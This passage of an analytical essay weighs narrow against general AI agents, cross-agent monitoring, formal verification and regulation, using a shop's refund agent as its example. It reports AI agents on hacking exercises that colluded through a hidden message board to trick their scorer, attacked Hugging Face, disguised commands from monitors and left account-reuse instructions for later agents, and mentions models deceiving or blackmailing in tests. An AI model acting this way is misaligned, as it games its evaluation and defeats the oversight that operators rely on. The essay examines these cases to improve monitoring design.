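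Each new version of an agent starts with an empty log, so an organization that changes its agent every week may never collect enough normal activity for an anomaly detector. But a change in a narrow agent's scope is at least visible, because someone has to add a tool or edit a policy. When staff start using a general assistant to screen job applicants, nobody has to change the system, so nothing prompts a new test.

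### Narrow agents that add up to a broad system

A company can also end up with a broad system by combining narrow ones. Suppose the shop has one agent that updates addresses and another that replaces lost parcels. A thief who has taken over a customer's account asks the first agent to change the address, then tells the second that a parcel never came, and the replacement is sent to the thief. Both agents did their jobs, and monitoring only one of them would show an ordinary request.

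The number of such combinations grows quickly. If three agents each have six tools and share none, their 18 tools form 153 pairs. Of these, 45 belong to a single agent. The other 108, about 71%, involve two agents, so if each agent has its own separate monitor, no monitor covers both tools in the pair.

Agents may also find ways to work together that nobody planned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. Each agent had its own task and was meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a shared message board that one agent had set up, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company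 that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to learn how the scorer worked.

The investigators judged that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments for the others. In one experiment, an agent took down its own practice target to see whether the system would load an easier version. A monitor with access only to that run might record it as a clumsy failure.

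The harm in this incident did not come from innocent steps, however. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, so a monitor reading a single agent's reasoning could have found plenty to flag. The incident is better evidence that isolation can fail and that agents can do more as a group than individually. It also casts some doubt on the logs a monitor would use, because about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained places where an agent had disguised the command it was running, though always on a small scale.

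Agents don't have to run at the same time to share resources. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A monitor that started fresh with each run would have had no record of where those accounts came from.

*From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the security company Irregular, draws a similar lesson from attacks in which people use AI agents. It argues that such an intrusion can be seen in the pattern of behavior across time, systems and organizations, and it recommends that companies log and limit whole sequences of their own agents' actions.

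For the shop, this means a monitor that covers all its agents, which seems to bring back the breadth that narrow agents were supposed to avoid. Sorting the log differently can help, as it did with mixed factory traffic. The agents together do many things, but a single order has a short history of purchase, delivery, and perhaps a return or replacement. If the agents' logs all include the order and customer numbers, the monitor can follow each order from one agent to the next. It could then require a person's approval for any replacement if the address had changed in the previous week. It would not detect agents that passed messages through a public website, so the shop would also have to control which outside sites its agents can reach.

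## What is lost by giving up generality, and is it the only route to verification?

A monitor that covers all of the shop's agents has to handle nearly as much variety as a monitor of one general assistant, so the shop might wonder whether to split up the work at all. Some writers think narrow systems are worth the trouble even for very advanced AI. Others expect general systems to prevail because they cost less and are more useful, in which case people would have to find ways to check the work of systems that can do almost anything.

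### The case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, rather than as the single mind with its own goals that writers have often pictured. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document. Enough services, including some that develop new ones, could together do whatever a general system could. Drexler calls this *comprehensive AI services*.

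Drexler holds that a service such as a translation system can have extensive knowledge of the world, and translate better because of it, while still only translating. Developers keep it bounded by training it hard for one task and restricting the information and resources it receives. The refund agent fits this description fairly well, since its model has knowledge of chemistry and the shop limits it mainly through its tools. But in the scoping tests, many single-task agents also answered unrelated questions.

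Dividing the work also lets services compete and check one another. Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. That looks optimistic after OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents cooperated through a message board, though he acknowledged that some conditions make collusion easier. He also claims only that services reduce, rather than solve, the problem of controlling general AI.

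Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, argues that developers can't guarantee that generative AI will follow its safety instructions, and that in some tests it has deceived people or tried to blackmail them. He says that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driving system won't misbehave in that way because their operating parameters are much narrower (New York Times, quoted in Goforth, *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, 2025). Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim from him, that nobody can really align large language models.

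Marcus is right that AlphaFold can't blackmail anyone, since it outputs only the positions of atoms. But it differs from a chatbot in almost every way, including its training data and the form of its output, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference in behavior comes from scope. AlphaFold is also a narrow model, whereas the refund agent is a general model with a narrow job and could still write a threatening message. Marcus's argument therefore supports building specialized models more than it supports giving general models narrow instructions.

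The physicist Anthony Aguirre objects to a combination of properties, not to generality alone. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, he sorts systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers systems with only one of these the least problematic. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Systems with two are more useful but riskier. He thinks nobody should build a system with high levels of all three until its developers can guarantee that it is secure.

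Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in the safety cases that engineers write for aircraft.

The refund agent is hard to classify because it acts alone but does only one job, while its model is general and highly capable. The shop could turn it into a general autonomous assistant in an afternoon by changing the prompt and adding tools. A rule about deployments might therefore permit a system that a rule about models would forbid.

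Aguirre expects humanity to lose surprisingly little by stopping short of all three, because scientists with powerful tools could do much of what a general AI would do. Cures for some diseases would take longer, which Aguirre calls a real loss. Aguirre answers that humanity can build general systems later, once they are safe, and almost everyone will still benefit. People who die waiting for a cure won't benefit, so the argument depends on how likely a disaster is.

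### What generality buys

Suppose a narrow agent costs the shop $10,000 a year to specify, test and monitor, and saves $2 each time it does a job that staff would otherwise do. It pays for itself if it does more than 5,000 jobs a year. Suppose also that 10 kinds of job come up 20,000 times a year each, and another 190 kinds come up 1,000 times each. Narrow agents make sense for the common jobs. For each rare kind, an agent would save $2,000 and cost $10,000, so the shop would leave those jobs to staff. But together the rare jobs make up 190,000 of the 390,000 jobs, or 49%. A general assistant could do them without a separate setup for each kind.

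People's needs also change partway through a task. An employee who asks for a summary of a contract may then ask what one clause means and later want a letter to the other company. With three narrow systems, the employee would have to notice that the job had changed, find the right system and explain the contract again.

Some of the services in Drexler's proposal develop new services, which may answer the cost argument. If AI reduced the yearly cost of a narrow agent from $10,000 to $1,000, an agent for each rare job would pay for itself too. A model could probably write the prompts and many of the tests, but someone at the shop would still have to decide what each of 200 agents may do, and that part of the cost may not fall nearly as fast.

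Competition pushes companies toward autonomy as well as breadth. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, responds to the idea that AI could remain a *tool*, which answers questions while people take all the actions. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of this idea, compared such a tool to Google Maps, which ranks possible routes and has no reason to trick the driver. Gwern thinks tools will lose to agents, partly because people are slow. If a person checks every step, the most that a faster AI can achieve is

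greatest speedup = 1 ÷ share of the time that the person takes

If an agent prepares a refund in one minute and an employee takes four minutes to approve it, an instant agent would make the process only 1.25 times as fast, while dropping the approval would make it five times as fast. The approval may also become less valuable as AI improves. Gwern says that by around 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance.

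Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which part of a problem to examine, and when to stop. It can also choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, even at a tool's job.

The refund agent is already an agent in Gwern's sense, so most of the essay doesn't count against narrow scope. But its last argument also applies to breadth, because a general system can do any narrow job by declining everything else. Michaud and colleagues' experiments add some support, since their networks could learn a hard task only after training on simpler ones. However, this argument doesn't account for the work of checking that the system really does decline everything else, and the tests with disguised questions suggest that this can take a lot of work.

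The web page *Aren't AIs just tools?* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI. It agrees that companies make AI agentic because it is good business and users want it, but adds that developers may not have much choice, because training a model to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent. Drexler expects nearly the opposite, that training will sharpen a system's focus on its task and that competition will give companies little reason to hand over strategic decisions. So far, companies have adopted both narrow agents, like Amazon's for refunds, and broader ones, like Crocs'.

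### Dangerous specialists

Avoiding general AI would not remove every serious risk. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wants to develop a biological weapon needs only a model with strong biological abilities. Large cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. Because AI has improved unevenly, the first society-wide harm could come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest. The article accepts that some risks, such as losing control of AI, do depend on general systems.

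One of its examples, the extreme flattery of GPT-4o, is less convincing. The flattery may have played a part in several suicides, which is evidence that a single ability can do harm, but GPT-4o was a general assistant.

Narrow scope gives a monitor little help in the biological case. Suppose a model predicts how changes to a virus affect its spread. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send it the same in-scope question. The shop has the same problem with photos of working lamps, but there the worst outcome is a wrongful refund. A general assistant may be easier to make safe in this respect. Its developer can refuse the most dangerous biology questions and still have a product, while the developer of the virus model would have to refuse many of the questions it was built to answer.

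Such a developer would have to rely more on knowing who its users are. Aguirre wants strong limits on the public release of powerful tools, like those on details of nuclear technology, because users can usually remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Drexler also warns that AI services could empower bad actors and make it easier to build dangerous general agents.

### What a proof needs

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input it could receive. A test covers only the inputs someone tried. The proof needs a mathematical model of the program and a *specification*, which states the property exactly. A fairly small program called a *proof checker* then checks every step of the proof.

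One of the best-known results in software verification is the proof of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that this proof shows the code does exactly what its specification says. Experts worked for years on the specification before any proof mattered. Specifying even a small component involves many choices. For a queue that several programs share, engineers must decide whether to prove that items leave in the order they arrived, that the queue never corrupts memory, or something else. They must also decide whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory.

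Narrow tasks have usable specifications more often than broad ones do. Nobody could write one for "help the staff with whatever they ask". But the shop would find that only some statements about refunds are suitable for proof:

| Statement | Could a proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| The checker never allows a return unless the verified customer owns the order. | Yes. The checker is a short program that compares two database entries. |
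| No customer receives more than $300 a day without a person's approval, even through several chats at once. | Yes, given a model of how simultaneous chats reserve money. |
| The agent refunds an opened lamp only if it is broken. | No. The software has no reliable record of whether the lamp works. |
| The agent is polite when it refuses. | No. Politeness has no mathematical definition that everyone accepts. |

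All four statements concern the same narrow job. Conversely, some very versatile software has a clear specification. CompCert, a verified compiler, translates C code into instructions for a processor. People can use it on code for almost any purpose, because the requirement that the translation behave like the original means the same thing for a game as for a payroll system.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares software to a car. The engine is like a database, with a clear function and a simple connection to everything else. The seat is like a user interface, which has to suit people's needs and tastes, and no formula can determine when it is right. The closer software is to its users, the harder it is to specify. By that measure, the refund agent is hard to specify even though its job is small, because most of its work is talking to customers.

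### A general model writes the proofs

For a long time, formal verification took too much expert work for most companies. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that changed this for one kind of property. Claude, a general-purpose model, wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

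The project started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for a crash. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper that builds on the project, explains how a test became something Claude could prove:

1. A compiler combines the library and its test into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors.
2. Other software adds mathematical descriptions of RISC-V and of how the Linux operating system runs a program, along with the requirement that the program never crash.
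3. The result is a specification which says, in essence, that the test always passes. The software generates all of it, so no person or language model writes any part by hand.

Claude then had to prove the statement, and a proof checker called Rocq accepted or rejected each attempt. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the finished proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. The proofs apply to every input under 64 megabytes, and a fuzz test could try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

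OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them. OpenNET puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines and Keles mentions a billion, either of which is far more than people could review.

Verification does not have to mean giving up generality. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because it doesn't matter if the model makes things up. A proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. Anyone who trusts the checker can accept the proof without knowing how the model thinks, what else it can do, or whether it is honest.

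So people can verify even a broad system's work, as long as the work comes in a form that a program can check against a fixed standard. The shop's refund checker works similarly on a much smaller scale, whichever system issues the refund.

### What the proofs leave open

*Pre-QED* shows that proofs like the Anthropic–Theorem ones cover only the way a fuzz test uses a library, so they can hold while the library still has bugs. For example, a library might be safe when a program opens a file, reads it once and closes it, but crash when the program reads the file twice. If the fuzz test never reads a file twice, the proof doesn't cover that crash. *Pre-QED* introduces broader tests that represent every permitted use of a library. Its researchers have released them for 29 libraries and invited others to prove them.

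The proofs also rely on the descriptions of RISC-V and Linux, which could contain mistakes. Keles would therefore like people to state which properties they have proved, and under what assumptions, instead of calling software "formally verified".

Never crashing is a weak property, since a program that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy it. Proving that the output is correct requires a fuller specification, which some libraries have. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common data compression method, follows its published standard.

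When no standard exists, developers may ask a model to write the specification too, which brings back the need to trust the model. Tolmach and Klaus give a mathematical example. Someone asked a model to write this claim in formal language:

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

The claim is false, because if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 5, or 45. But the model's version required *x* to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable, and the checker correctly accepted a worthless proof.

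Mistakes like this are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that wrote statements of graduate-level mathematics. The checking software could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In tests where models described real software, nearly all the descriptions had valid syntax, but they matched the software's behavior only about 46% of the time. When researchers asked Claude to describe one program, it essentially returned the textbook version of the program's method. A second model can help review specifications, but in another study such reviewers missed a quarter of the faults.

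These proofs don't establish anything about the model that wrote them. Claude could write a valid proof and also delete a file it had no permission to touch. The fixes also need review, since a change to a library could remove a useful feature or add a backdoor without causing a crash. A company that gives a proof-writing agent internet access still has to monitor what the agent does there.

Aguirre hopes that proofs will eventually cover the AI as well, for instance by showing that a person can always shut it down. The chapter suggests starting with wrappers, the software around a model, which seems realistic, since the refund checker is one. The code that runs a language model is ordinary software, and someone might prove that it never crashes. But proofs about the model's behavior face a harder problem than length, because that behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, and "never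 deceives a customer" is as hard to write in mathematics as "is polite".

### Purpose and generality in law

Lawmakers also find it easier to write rules for systems with a known purpose. The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on a system's *intended purpose*, the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system for screening job applicants generally counts as high-risk and has to meet strict requirements, but the refund agent probably doesn't.

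The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, however the provider sells them (as quoted in Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). The heaviest duties apply to models that could pose risks across the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

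Wang and colleagues consider generality a poor target for regulation. Systems that score loan applicants, tenants and job candidates all help make decisions about people, so similar rules on discrimination, explanation and privacy make sense for each. A general model can do the same work, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce code. Unsuitable stories, invented legal citations and insecure code have little in common. A rule for the whole model can't address those differences, so regulators have to rely on technical properties such as the model's size or the amount of computation used to train it. These are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of harm.

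Some legislation also applies rules written for one kind of AI to the other. Wang and colleagues mention a New Mexico bill that covered systems that generate content but required developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender's scoring model has such factors, but a chatbot has nothing comparable.

General models are also hard to evaluate, for a related reason. A task-specific system has an obvious goal to test, a limited range of inputs, and known correct answers that let different evaluators repeat the test. General models have none of these by default. Evaluators instead measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues describe the link between those scores and performance on real tasks as often quite tenuous. An acne prescriber would therefore be easier to review than a general medical assistant.

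Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators focus on uses and their effects, use technical thresholds sparingly, and consider everything that could prevent a harm, including safeguards outside the AI system. This approach would suit the refund agent. But Wang and colleagues would still class the agent's model as general-purpose after fine-tuning, so the model's developer and the shop could have different duties for the same conversation.

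Rules about uses also have gaps. At least two of the Claude models that broke into outside systems during hacking exercises were internal or early versions, so a rule about customers' uses would not have covered them. A defect in a general model can also spread to every product built on it, which is a reason to keep some rules for the model itself. And if the shop's staff start to screen job applicants with the general assistant, they may unknowingly bring it under the Act's high-risk rules.

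### Keeping some of the generality

Aguirre suggests building *composite systems*, in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can monitor. The whole system may be general and highly capable, but no component comes close to being both. The shop could try a looser version by splitting its general assistant into 20 roles that run on the same model, each with its own tools, policy and monitor. Unlike in Aguirre's design, every component would contain a highly general model, so the limits on each role would be only as strong as the software that enforced them.

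The roles would create new problems. If the shop's software sends 98% of requests to the right role, a job that passes through three roles will be sent correctly at every step only 94% of the time. Each monitor would also have less data to learn from, since a role that handles five sessions a day would take about five and a half years to collect 10,000 of them. And a trick that works on the refund role may work on the others, since they share a model. The shop would probably do best to create separate roles for common or risky work, such as refunds, and have people approve actions in the rest. It would also need the monitor that tracks orders from one agent to another.

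The shop could instead give up the assistant's autonomy and keep its generality. The assistant would read, draft and advise on any subject, but only staff could send money or change records. This would prevent the assistant from issuing a wrongful refund itself. But it would take staff time that Gwern expects companies to be unwilling to provide, and tired employees might approve bad advice.

Another possibility is to use the general model only during development. Drexler separates the systems that develop a service from the service itself, and the Anthropic–Theorem project was similar in that it needed Claude to write the proofs but not to run the libraries. For address changes, a general model could write an ordinary program, and the shop could test it or have the model prove its main properties. Customers would then use only the program, which they can't persuade to do anything else. Someone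 would still have to review the specification, and a change of policy might require a new program and a new proof. The method also works only for jobs that fixed rules can handle, so the shop would still need a model in the conversation to judge a photo of a lamp.
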